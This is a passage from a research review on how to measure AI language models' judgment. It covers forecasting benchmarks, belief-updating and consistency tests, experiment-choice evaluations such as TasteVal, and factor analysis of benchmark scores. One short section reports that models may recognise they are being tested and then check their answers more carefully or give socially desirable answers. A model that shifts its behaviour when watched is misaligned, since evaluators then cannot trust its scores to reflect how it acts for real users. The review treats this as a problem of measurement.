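GPT-5 ranked last of the three models in one format and first in the other. This may be partly because the researchers turned off reasoning for Grok 4 Fast and Claude Sonnet 4, which otherwise ran out of space. Step-by-step reasoning may help more when a model has to produce its own answer than when it can eliminate options.

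Some evidence suggests that the picture puzzles measure abstract reasoning in models. Models' scores on them correlated .87 with their scores on ARC-AGI 2, a benchmark of visual puzzles. But only six models had both scores, so the true correlation could be from about .20 to .99. The correlation also doesn't show that either test predicts forecasting ability.

### What a model can do and what it does by default

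Psychologists distinguish maximal performance (what people can do when they try) from typical performance (what they do by default). Yagudin and colleagues note that intelligence tests measure maximal performance, while rationality often shows in typical performance. The Cognitive Reflection Test depends on this difference, because it doesn't warn people that the obvious answer is wrong.

A model's effort on a test depends partly on its settings. Step-by-step reasoning clearly helped on Avena and colleagues' counterintuitive problems, but Haznitrama and colleagues found that turning reasoning off improved scores on multiple-choice text matrices. Turning on every aid therefore may not produce a model's best performance. Default settings may not show its typical performance either, because a company using the model for forecasting may choose different ones.

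A model may also recognise that it is taking a test. Some of the stronger models in Avena and colleagues' study named the famous puzzle behind a disguised problem. A model that recognises a trick question may check its answer more carefully than it would in ordinary work, so the test would measure its best performance instead of its typical performance. On a questionnaire, a model that recognises the test could give answers that make it look good. Contreras cites evidence that more capable models are more biased towards socially desirable answers. To see what a model does by default, a tester could ask for a briefing on a company's chances of bankruptcy and check whether the model looks up how often similar companies fail.

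### Who or what took the test

When a person takes a test and later makes a forecast, the test score describes the forecaster. An AI's score could describe the trained model, a character it has been prompted to play, or a complete agent with search tools and notes. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) presents each questionnaire item in a separate request, with no memory of earlier answers, which keeps one answer from influencing the next. But a forecasting agent works in very different conditions, with long instructions and pages of search results in its context.

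Prompts can change a model's score considerably. In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (2025), models told to be more open-minded scored higher on an open-mindedness questionnaire and changed their position more often after reading a counterargument. In this case, the questionnaire did reflect a difference in behaviour. But it measured the Big Five trait called open-mindedness, which mostly covers curiosity, imagination and interest in art. The models also became more likely to change position in both directions, so the prompt may just have made them easier to persuade. *MillStone* (2025) avoids self-description by counting a model as open-minded on an issue if different arguments lead it to different positions, but a model that accepts every argument would also meet that standard.

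A prompted character can also change what a model says about itself without changing what it does. Kocielnik and colleagues gave models 30 characters to play, which generally made their self-descriptions more consistent between conversations. Nine of the models had shown no link between self-description and behaviour, and playing a character did not create one in any of them. An organisation that wants to know how its forecasting agent will perform should therefore test that agent with the prompt, tools and settings it will use.

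Researchers also have to decide what counts as one test taker. If GPT-4o takes a test 500 times, all 500 sets of answers come from one model, unlike the answers in a survey of 500 people. Contreras weighted the repeated answers so that 25 models counted as 25 test takers, which is the right approach for a claim about differences between models.

### No test of the tests against forecasts

No published study appears to have given language models a forecasting-proficiency battery and checked whether the scores predict the models' forecasting accuracy. Zhou and colleagues used many similar tasks but did not compare the results with forecasts. The nearest study, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), used checks designed for forecasts rather than human tests. It found that models with more logically consistent probabilities tended to have better Brier scores.

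Such a study would need many models. With 25, researchers can't distinguish a correlation from zero unless it exceeds about .40. They would need about 150 to have a good chance of detecting a correlation as weak as the −.23 for Raven's matrices in the Good Judgment Project. Closely related versions of one model wouldn't count as fully separate cases. Researchers would also have to account for general capability, because newer models tend to be better at both puzzles and forecasting.

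## Tests of belief updating and consistency in models

Researchers can study how a model handles evidence by examining its forecasts instead of asking it to describe itself. They can add a piece of news to a question and measure how far the model's probability moves, or ask several related questions and check whether the answers are consistent. They can run both kinds of test without waiting for the outcome.

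### How a rational forecaster's probabilities move

A rational forecaster expects their next forecast to equal their current one, on average. Someone who says 60% today but expects to say 70% next week already has a reason to say 70% now. Statisticians call a sequence of probabilities with no expected change a martingale.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, used this property to build a test that works even when nobody knows what the right probabilities were. A rational forecaster's movement (the sum of the squared changes so far) should on average equal the fall in uncertainty, where uncertainty is p(1 − p) for a forecast of p. The benchmark for tournament forecasters is a special case of this rule, because uncertainty is zero once the outcome is known and total movement should then average the p(1 − p) of the first forecast.

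Suppose a forecaster goes from 50% to 95% after a leak about a merger, then back to 80% after a denial:

| Forecast | Squared change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.2025 | 0.0475 |
| 80% | 0.0225 | 0.16 |

Movement is 0.225, but uncertainty has fallen by only 0.09. The two quantities need to match only on average, so this difference doesn't show that the forecaster made a mistake.

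A coin example from the paper shows that movement can equal the starting uncertainty on average without equaling it on any single path. Someone forecasting whether two tosses will both come up heads starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to zero and movement is 0.0625. If it is heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, so movement is 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so average movement is 0.1875, which equals the starting uncertainty (0.25 × 0.75).

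For one step from p to q, movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty by

(2p − 1)(p − q).

In the merger example, the step from 50% contributes nothing and the step from 95% to 80% contributes 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135, the entire gap. The test therefore detects a habit of falling back towards 50%. It would miss a forecaster who always jumps from 50% to 75%, although those jumps are perfectly predictable. It also needs many questions, because a single path counts as evidence only if its movement is extreme. Movement should average at most 0.25 for a path that starts at 50%, but the tightest cutoff that Augenblick and Rabin report proving, at 95% confidence, is 2.07. Their simulations suggest that the true cutoff is closer to 1.31.

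When the test was applied to more than 3,000 human forecasters, their beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty could justify. People whose beliefs moved a lot on one event also tended to move a lot on others, so the measure captures something stable about a person. The test can also catch faults that calibration misses. For example, a forecaster who forgets all but the latest clue can be perfectly calibrated even though their forecasts swing far too much.

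### Do models update too little or too much?

People who updated their forecasts often and in small steps tended to be more accurate, but a model's small updates might only mean that it responds too little to new information. Experiments have reached different conclusions about whether models update too much or too little, partly because they tested responses to different things.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, studied how beliefs change while a model reasons. They gave six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, forecasting questions, opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite counterarguments, and decisions on whether to accept research papers. GPT-4o read each step of the reasoning and estimated the probability it expressed. The researchers then fitted a line:

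change in belief = a + M × starting belief.

M is zero for a rational reasoner. A positive M means that high probabilities tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, a pattern the researchers call entrenchment. With step-by-step reasoning, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for research papers and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. An M of 0.037 means that the change per step is about two percentage points higher for a belief that starts at 80% than for one that starts at 20%. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, M was never significantly different from zero.

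Stubbornness is one explanation for a positive M, but overly cautious first guesses would also produce it. A model that gives a probability of 60% before reasoning, when the information it already has supports 65%, will tend to raise its estimate as it reasons. The experiment also focused on the models' own reasoning, so it provides little evidence of how they respond to news.

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) tested six small open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,613 pairs of Metaculus questions and news items. The models forecast each question as of the day it opened and again after reading a later headline, and the researchers compared each change with the change in the human crowd's forecast. The models generally changed their forecasts too little, and the direction (up, down or unchanged) matched the crowd's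 in only 22% to 35% of cases. When asked only which way the news should move the forecast, the best model matched the crowd 49% of the time.

Some underreaction was almost inevitable in this comparison because the crowd's forecast reflected everything that had happened since the question opened, while the model saw one headline. However, giving models the full sequence of headlines did not help, and made the two larger reasoning models worse at matching the crowd's direction. The models also answered on a scale from 1 to 10, which is too coarse to express a shift of two or three percentage points.

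Model size probably matters too. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger models' updates agreed much better with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The correlation between agreement and the logarithm of model size was .906. All the models tested still updated too little.

Models can be stubborn and easily swayed in the same task. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then showed them advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy. If a model is 75% sure of its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to

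(0.75 × 0.3) / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7) ≈ 56%,

so it should keep its answer. The main model, Gemma 3 12B, changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see what it had first said, and in 32.5% when the researchers hid this. Yet models gave opposing advice too much weight compared with supporting advice. A single scale from stubborn to changeable would miss this combination.

The strongest evidence of overreaction comes from *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched for the best combination of ingredients or conditions, such as a solvent and a temperature for a chemical reaction. They chose a batch of experiments, saw the results and chose again. Another model read their reasoning and estimated the probability they gave each option of being in the best combination.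 Movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty at every step, and M was negative, which means high probabilities tended to fall back. The same happened when the researchers replaced the chemical names with unrelated words, such as types of car.

Akke and colleagues also found a flaw in earlier uses of both tests: random errors in measuring beliefs make even a rational agent seem to overreact. Suppose a rational agent's beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points, and measurement adds random errors with a standard deviation of 10. The expected M is then

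−0.1² / (0.2² + 0.1²) = −0.2,

although the true value is zero. The overreaction remained after they corrected for this. The same bias would make He and colleagues' positive scores too low, if anything.

Whether testers should remove noise depends on its source. If the model itself gives 40% and then 60% on the same evidence, that inconsistency is a problem for anyone relying on its forecasts, and the test should count it. If another model misreads its reasoning, that is measurement error and should be removed. Akke and colleagues' correction also assumes that the errors are random, but a model that writes mostly about its latest promising result could seem to overreact even if its beliefs have hardly changed. The tested model's choice of experiments supported the measured beliefs (a correlation of .76), but an experimenter may reasonably try an option without thinking it is the best.

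The strength of the evidence might explain some of the disagreement. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Akke and colleagues cite work in which language models also overreact to weak signals, and a few noisy laboratory results are weak evidence. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* describes something like the opposite error, with models tending to avoid extreme probabilities even when market odds implied near certainty. But that analysis looked only at outcomes that happened, so a more cautious probability was bound to look like a mistake. The studies also used different models and measured beliefs differently, so comparing them can't settle the matter.

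A simpler test is whether the order of evidence changes a model's judgment. Suppose one clue multiplies the odds of guilt by four and a second, independent clue doubles them. A juror who starts at 50% should end at 89%, whichever clue comes first. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models' probabilities of conviction depended on the order, and fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. Telling the models to update as Bayesians did not remove the effect.

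### Updating during research, and training for it

Forecasting agents mostly benefit from updating as they research. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* tracked two agents' probability estimates as they gathered information. On 229 ForecastBench questions, one agent's Brier score improved from 0.200 to 0.160, with little change over the last quarter of its research. Both agents became more confident on all three benchmarks, but their forecasts did not always improve.

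To compare how models update, researchers need to give them the same evidence in the same order. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) recorded search results for 150 prediction-market questions every two days and later replayed them to several models. Letting a model carry forward its last forecast and notes mainly made its forecasts steadier, and it scored about as well as when it reread all the evidence. The forecasts could be steadier because they were less noisy or because the model was more attached to its first forecast, which Kumaran and colleagues' results make plausible. Hiding the earlier forecast but keeping the notes would help distinguish these explanations.

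Models can follow an updating rule that they don't use by default. In the experiment on the order of evidence, large models given exact formulas for several styles of updating changed their probabilities in the right direction and by about the right amount. He and colleagues also describe work in which Linlu Qiu and others trained models to imitate an ideal Bayesian (*Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models*, 2025). Without that training, the models did not revise their estimates of a user's preferences over several rounds as a Bayesian would. This kind of training needs tasks for which someone can calculate the ideal answer. Nobody can do that for the chance that a ceasefire will hold, so the training would have to carry over from simpler problems to help with real forecasts.

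### How an inconsistent forecaster can lose money for certain

Suppose a model gives a government a 60% chance of surviving the year and, when asked separately, a 55% chance of falling. By those forecasts, $60 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the government survives, and $55 is fair for one that pays $100 if it falls. Someone who relied on the forecasts and bought both tickets would pay $115 and get back $100 whatever happened, a certain loss of $15.

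*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, by Daniel Paleka and colleagues, applies this idea to ten logical rules. It scores each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model in a simulated market, where the same gap yields more profit near 0% or 100%. For an event and its opposite, forecasts of 89% and 1% add up to ten points less than 100%, and forecasts of 50% and 60% add up to ten points more, but the first pair guarantees more than five times as much profit.

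The researchers tested eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the correlations between violations and Brier scores for six of the rules. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
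| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | .60 | −.36 |
| Paraphrase | Rewording A leaves P(A) unchanged | .57 | .13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is no higher than P(B) | .51 | .21 |
| And | P(A and B) fits the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | .68 | .54 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | .92 | .71 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the average of P(A if B) and P(A if not B), weighted by the chance of each | .20 | −.11 |
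| All ten rules | | .62 | .49 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy much better than the negation check, perhaps because a model needs some understanding of how events are connected to pass it. But with so few models, the best of ten checks will look more predictive than it is. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, is also a serious alternative to the combined score as a predictor. Its error rates correlated .55 and .38 with Brier scores on the same two sets of questions. Much of the link between consistency and accuracy may therefore exist because more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate.

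### When consistency improves accuracy

Making a model more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka's team adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove contradictions. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules the team had targeted, but did not reliably make them more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, published in November 2026. They started with a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the web but was still far from consistent. Its average squared error on negations was 0.047, equivalent to its probabilities for a question and its opposite missing a total of 100% by about 22 points. For each question, they generated related ones, such as its opposite and a series of stricter and looser versions. They then trained a small model to revise all the forecasts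 together, using the reasoning behind them. On 1,587 later ForecastBench questions, this cut three measures of inconsistency by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations on stricter and looser versions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent set of probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
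| Untrained language model | +4.0% | −100% |

The untrained model made the forecasts perfectly consistent on this measure but less accurate. Moving to the nearest consistent probabilities helped only a little because this method doesn't account for which forecast had better support. In the government example, it would turn 60% and 55% into 52.5% and 47.5% even if the 55% came from a careful count of votes in parliament and the 60% from a guess. Reading the reasoning behind the forecasts can help to distinguish the count from the guess, and without that reasoning the trained model's improvement in Brier score shrank to 2.7%. The training also rewarded accuracy directly, so consistency can't explain all of the improvement.

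A model's choices can also be inconsistent with its forecasts. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four models forecast all 104 matches and bet up to $100 of play money on each. A bet makes sense only if the bettor's probability is higher than the one implied by the odds, so it is a mistake to back a team you give a 70% chance of winning if the odds imply 75%. Grok's stakes correlated strongly with its confidence (r = .85) but only weakly with its supposed advantage over the market (r = .13). It still earned the best return of the four, about 10%, in a tournament where favourites won more often than the odds implied. Betting $100 on the favourite in every match would have earned about the same return, so Grok's profit is not evidence that it bet sensibly given its forecasts.

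### Updating and consistency as traits

A trait measure should rank models similarly across tasks. The scores published by He and colleagues are somewhat encouraging, with rank correlations of .66 to .77 between the three subjects for step-by-step reasoning without a special prompt. But with only six models, correlations of this size could be due to chance. The ranking would also have to hold in other settings, and a model's tendency to drift during its own reasoning may not predict how it responds to news.

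The link with accuracy is also uncertain. He and colleagues found that scores further from zero were associated with worse Brier scores on forecasting questions, but they did not establish such a link for decisions on research papers. Their comparison included prompts that told models to hold on to their first view, and they adjusted for the choice of prompt. They also adjusted for the choice of model, so the result provides little evidence about whether the test would identify the better of two models.

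A model can also pass the movement test and most of the consistency checks without any judgment. If it never changes its forecast, it has no movement and no fall in uncertainty, so it passes the movement test until the outcome is known. If it also answers 50% to everything, it satisfies seven of the ten consistency rules. It fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5, and it fails two others that involve similar calculations. On the news questions, those three checks had the highest correlations with Brier scores, so a short consistency test should include them. Testers should also report accuracy beside consistency, since a model that always says 50% can't get a Brier score better than 0.25.

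## Experiments that isolate a model's judgment

Some forecasting tests give several models the same evidence, so that differences in research skill can't affect the results. Researchers have also studied judgment outside forecasting by letting models choose experiments while a fixed assistant carries them out.

### Bench to the Future 2

*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) introduced Bench to the Future 2, a set of 1,417 pastcasting questions on subjects such as regulation, court cases and diplomacy. The questions date from October 2025 and resolved by the end of December. The researchers saved about 10,000 web pages for each question, roughly 15 million in all, and AI agents can search only this frozen collection. All five researchers work for FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, and their own system is among those compared.

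Searching the live web with a date filter instead would have risked leaking the answers. When Tao and colleagues repeated some of their recorded searches after the outcomes were known, the results came close to revealing the answer to between 43% and 92% of the questions, depending on the search service, even with date filters on.

Liptay and colleagues tested four models in two ways. First, each model did its own research, with up to ten rounds of searching and reading. Then all four received the same research summaries from an earlier project and could not search further. Scores are on the 0 to 1 scale, where always stating the base rate would give about 0.20. The paper calls resolution "refinement".

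| Model | Brier score, own research | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score, same research | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 0.073 | 0.153 | 0.015 | 0.061 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.012 | 0.067 | 0.141 | 0.012 | 0.069 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.057 | 0.156 | 0.026 | 0.068 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.039 | 0.163 | 0.020 | 0.056 |

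Opus beat Gemini by 0.012 when each did its own research and lost by 0.012 when both read the same summaries. A single accuracy score therefore mixes at least two abilities. The error interval for the first gap runs from 0.002 to 0.021. The paper gives no interval for the second, but its other intervals suggest a similar width, so both gaps are probably real but could be small.

The title of FutureSearch's *Opus 4.6 does better research, Gemini 3.1 has better judgment* is the company's own conclusion. The claim about research has some separate support from 169 web research tasks that FutureSearch also runs, on which Opus 4.6 scored 0.553 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.478 (higher is better).

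The claim about Gemini's judgment is less secure because it depends on one prompt and one set of summaries. When the researchers gave Gemini a longer prompt with forecasting tips, its score on the same summaries improved from 0.141 to 0.129. That improvement is as large as its lead over Opus, and they don't report how Opus did with the longer prompt. An earlier Gemini model was the best forecaster in the project that produced the summaries, so the summaries may suit Gemini.

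The first condition may also leak information about later events. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) notes that the search tool ranks pages with a live Google search before removing those outside the collection, so later events can affect the ranking. Such a leak would help only agents that search, which would make research skill look more important than it is.

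A cleaner design would have every model forecast from every model's research notes. With four models, that makes 16 combinations. The results would show whether one model's notes improve every model's forecasts, and whether one model forecasts best regardless of which model took the notes.

### The best calibrated agent was the least accurate

When the agents did their own research, Grok 4.20 had the lowest calibration error but the worst Brier score. Liptay and colleagues compare Grok to a meteorologist who always gives London's base rate for rain. The comparison is exaggerated, because that meteorologist would have zero resolution, and Grok's was about half of Opus's.

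The summaries raised Grok's resolution from 0.039 to 0.056, but its calibration error rose from 0.003 to 0.020, so its score barely changed. The comparison is approximate because Grok had answered only 1,300 of the questions when it did its own research. A model's calibration can apparently change with the evidence it has, so a model that is well calibrated in one setting may not be in another.

Calibration is also easier to fix than resolution. If a model's 80% forecasts come true 70% of the time, a developer can replace 80% with 70%. A perfect correction would leave a Brier score equal to uncertainty minus resolution. For forecasts from the same summaries, that gives about 0.129 for Gemini, 0.130 for GPT-5.4, 0.137 for Opus and 0.142 for Grok. GPT-5.4 would move from third place to a near tie for first. A real correction would work less well because developers would have to estimate it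 from earlier questions. Still, which model has the best judgment for a user may depend on whether that user can recalibrate its forecasts.

### What the strongest system's rationales emphasised

FutureSearch's own system was the most accurate, scoring 0.119 to Opus's 0.130 on the 1,367 questions both answered. To learn what it did differently, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro read each final rationale and rank the ten CHAMPS KNOW principles by prominence. The table shows how often four of them ranked in the top three.

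| Principle | FutureSearch's system | Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-mortems and post-mortems | 37.8% | 9.5% | 4.3% | 6.8% |
| Other perspectives | 20.3% | 5.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Wildcards | 2.9% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Hunting for information | 38.0% | 94.3% | 84.4% | 97.4% |

In a pre-mortem, forecasters imagine that their forecast was wrong and ask what the most likely reasons are. Liptay and colleagues conclude that the main difference is awareness of uncertainty and of the limits of one's knowledge.

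Part of this difference comes from the ranking method, which selects exactly three top principles for each rationale. Hunting for information was in the top three for 94% of Opus's rationales but only 38% of the system's, so the combined total for the other principles had to be 56 percentage points higher for the system. The company's expert forecasters dropped that principle from the main comparison as unrealistic, because the system's rationales follow a designed structure. That structure may also have produced the pre-mortems, for example if it includes a section on what could go wrong.

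The three single agents don't show the same pattern either. Gemini forecast better than GPT-5.4 but emphasised pre-mortems less. The researchers call the ranking subjective, and a rationale may not reflect how a model reached its forecast. Pre-mortems may well help, but testing this would require adding them to one system and changing nothing else.

### What human experts found wrong

Expert forecasters also reviewed 130 of Opus 4.6's forecasts, chosen because they were among its least accurate or fell furthest behind FutureSearch's system. They thought most of these forecasts were good, but found significant reasoning errors in 24. In some, Opus relied on a base rate after the process behind it had been disrupted, or showed that an extreme outcome was unlikely and then underestimated the chance of a milder one. In others, it misjudged political or business leaders' incentives, or whether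 they would do what they had said.

One question was whether Nigeria's university lecturers' union would declare a nationwide strike of at least a week between 15 October and the end of 2025. The union had started a two-week warning strike on 13 October, too early to count. Opus gave a 72% chance of a new strike, mainly because the union's president had said the next phase would be total, with "no going back". At the same press conference, he had said the union would meet after the warning strike to decide its next step. Opus noted this while researching but left it out of its final reasoning.

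FutureSearch's system gave 30%. It cited progress on five of the union's seven demands and the union's habit of giving the government several weeks to act after suspending a warning strike. The union suspended the strike on 22 October and signed an agreement in December without calling another strike.

The outcome alone doesn't show that 72% was a bad forecast. The forgotten remark is better evidence of poor judgment, since Opus had the information and didn't use it.

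Another case shows that judgment is hard to separate from research. Opus gave a 30% chance that Brazil's lower house would pass a long-delayed environmental bill. The house passed it 12 days before Brazil hosted the COP30 climate summit. Liptay and colleagues found that none of Opus's 17 searches mentioned the summit, and that it never looked into why the government might want the bill passed then. Deciding what to look for also takes judgment, and tests that supply the evidence don't measure that part of it. In a second run, Opus came across the summit but still gave the bill only a 35% chance.

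The review covered few forecasts that turned out well, so it would have missed cases in which Opus was right for bad reasons. The comparison with a better system, meant to guard against hindsight, does so only partly because it favours questions on which that system came closer to the truth, sometimes by luck.

### Results from newer models

In Bench to the Future 3, FutureSearch tested newer models on 2,386 questions between June and August 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.120, close to FutureSearch's own system at 0.116 and ahead of Opus 4.8 (0.132) and GPT-6 Astra (0.135, at a low effort setting). All the agents did their own research, so the results don't show whether Opus 5 beat the other models because of its judgment.

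The software a model runs in can also affect its score, which complicates comparisons between models. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's score improved by 0.009 when it ran in its developer's agent software instead of FutureSearch's. That improvement is nearly as large as the gap between Opus 4.6 and Gemini. The same switch made no significant difference to Opus 4.8 at high effort.

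Wang and colleagues compared eight recent models with and without research on 287 questions, using ForecastBench's index, where an uninformed guess scores 50. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without research, at 55.0. But it read less than one page per question and gained only 2.4 points from research, while Kimi K3, an open model that read many more pages, rose from 51.4 to 57.2. With research, GPT-6 Astra was the most accurate, at 58.4, about a point ahead of Opus 5.5.

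Across the eight models, the gain from research correlated strongly with the number of pages read (rank correlation .83) but not clearly with accuracy before the research (.24). The contrast with Opus 4.6, which had gained a lot from its own research, suggests that research habits can change between versions of a model or between software setups.

In the newest test with fixed evidence, Tao and colleagues gave four models the same recorded search results and scored them on the 144 questions that had resolved by then. Three models were hard to tell apart, with final Brier scores between 0.217 and 0.220, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.244. Changing the search service that supplied the results moved one model's score by up to 0.043, more than the spread between models. With results from another service, Sonnet 5 nearly caught up with the rest. If judgment is a stable trait, models should rank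 in much the same order whichever evidence they read, and this small test gives little sign of that.

The models did make clear errors of judgment. One question depended on whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. All four models had read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, yet three of them gave probabilities between 43% and 60%, while the market gave 6%. But on the forecasts that trailed the market most, Tao and colleagues attribute nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models had not seen as to such misreadings. This split is rough because the causes were assigned by one of the tested models, which had access to the outcomes.

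### TasteVal: choosing experiments

Scientists face a similar problem to forecasters when they decide which experiment is worth running before they know the result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this judgment in AI development with eight unpublished problems. In a sample problem left out of the test, the task is to choose the best set of web pages, in nine languages, for training a small language model.

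The tested model describes an experiment in words. A coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results without interpreting them. The tested model then draws its conclusions and proposes the next experiment. This cycle repeats until the tested model has used 40 hours on one graphics processor. Every tested model works with the same coding agent, so differences in programming skill should matter little. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and used their best attempt on each problem as the baseline.

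Their main measure, the compute multiplier, compares how much computing time the model and the expert need to reach the same result. If the model takes 20 hours to reach the score the expert finished with after 40, the multiplier is 40 / 20 = 2. If the model finishes behind, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. For example, if the model finishes after 40 hours with a score the expert passed after 10, the multiplier is 10 / 40 = 0.25. The researchers average the multipliers over six runs per problem and then over the problems. They compare the newest models with Opus 5 first, then convert the result to the human scale.

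Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37). Its final results improved on a deliberately weak solution by only about 14% more than the experts' results did, so its advantage was mostly speed. This is still impressive because the comparison is between a model's average run and the best human attempt.

The researchers had Opus 4.8 do both jobs to check that dividing the work had not distorted the results. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it directed the separate coder, which suggests that the division made little difference for Opus 4.8. The check doesn't address whether other companies' models might find it harder to direct a coder made by Anthropic.

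The problems also give quick and clear feedback, which most real decisions don't. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn hid how they would score the solutions, and Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance. The experts could see the scoring method, so the lower figure understates how the model would compare with experts who couldn't see it either.

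Models were worse than experts at telling real improvements from random variation. The best experts began by measuring how much scores varied when nothing important had changed, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Akke and colleagues found a similar tendency to overreact to noisy results in chemistry. Fable 5.1 still had a multiplier of 1.72, though the margin of error ran from 0.75 to 3.70. A model can apparently choose experiments efficiently overall even if it handles individual results carelessly.

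### Does judgment carry over from one domain to another?

If judgment were a single trait, models that forecast well should also choose experiments well. No published study seems to have tested this directly, but five models appear in both Bench to the Future 3 and TasteVal.

| Model | Forecasting score (lower is better) | Compute multiplier (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.120 | 1.29 |
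| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.132 | 0.84 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.135 | 1.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.137 | 0.59 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.149 | 0.59 |

Models that forecast better tended to choose experiments better, with a rank correlation of about .67, but five models are too few to rule out chance. Effort settings may also have affected the rankings. GPT-6 Astra came third in the forecasting test and first in TasteVal, possibly because it ran at low effort in forecasting and at maximum effort in TasteVal.

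Four models appear in both TasteVal and Wang and colleagues' study. Their order in TasteVal exactly matches their order in forecasting without research, but not their order with research. One would expect this if judgment carried over and research habits didn't. But an exact match would occur by chance one time in 24, and this is only one of several possible comparisons.

Even a strong correlation between forecasting skill and experimental skill could reflect general capability. To establish a shared trait of judgment, researchers would have to show that the correlation holds among models of similar general capability.

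In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had models do both tasks in one study. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five cheap experiments for each, working once alone and once as a team. They set a threshold for each experiment, estimated the probability that it would pass, and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were. A separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments, and AI auditors judged the results.

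The models were better at proposing experiments than at choosing among them. The AI judges rated 194 of the 415 proposals as sound, valuable and new, but there was no clear evidence that a model's top choice was better than the first experiment it wrote down. The models' forecasts were more accurate than a base rate, but not measurably more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the proposals. The extra reading a model did to design the experiments apparently did little to improve its forecasts.

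Judging other people's research ideas may be different again. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for a coin toss. Its successor, Fable 5.1, did at least roughly as well as the best experts in TasteVal. However, *TASTE* measures agreement with expert opinion, while TasteVal uses measured results. In TasteVal, someone else has also already chosen the problem, so a model can do very well without being able to tell which problems are worth solving.

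## Whether general benchmark batteries measure judgment

A model that forecasts well and also chooses experiments well might be good at most things. Developers usually publish a new model's scores on a dozen or more benchmarks, which are fixed sets of graded tasks, such as science questions or programming jobs. A separate test of judgment is worth having only if it helps predict forecasting accuracy beyond what those scores already predict.

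### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis estimates how many separate abilities explain a set of test scores. Psychologists developed it to analyze people's scores on many tests. Researchers studying AI treat each model as a test taker and each benchmark as a test item.

With one factor, the equation for a model's score on a benchmark is

score = λg + s.

Here g is the model's general ability, λ is the loading (as in the questionnaire model), and s is everything specific to that benchmark, including noise. If all the scores are standardised, the correlation between two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings. For example, a maths benchmark with a loading of .9 and a physics benchmark with a loading of .8 should correlate at .72. If they correlate at .85, they share something that the other benchmarks don't, and the analyst may need a second factor.

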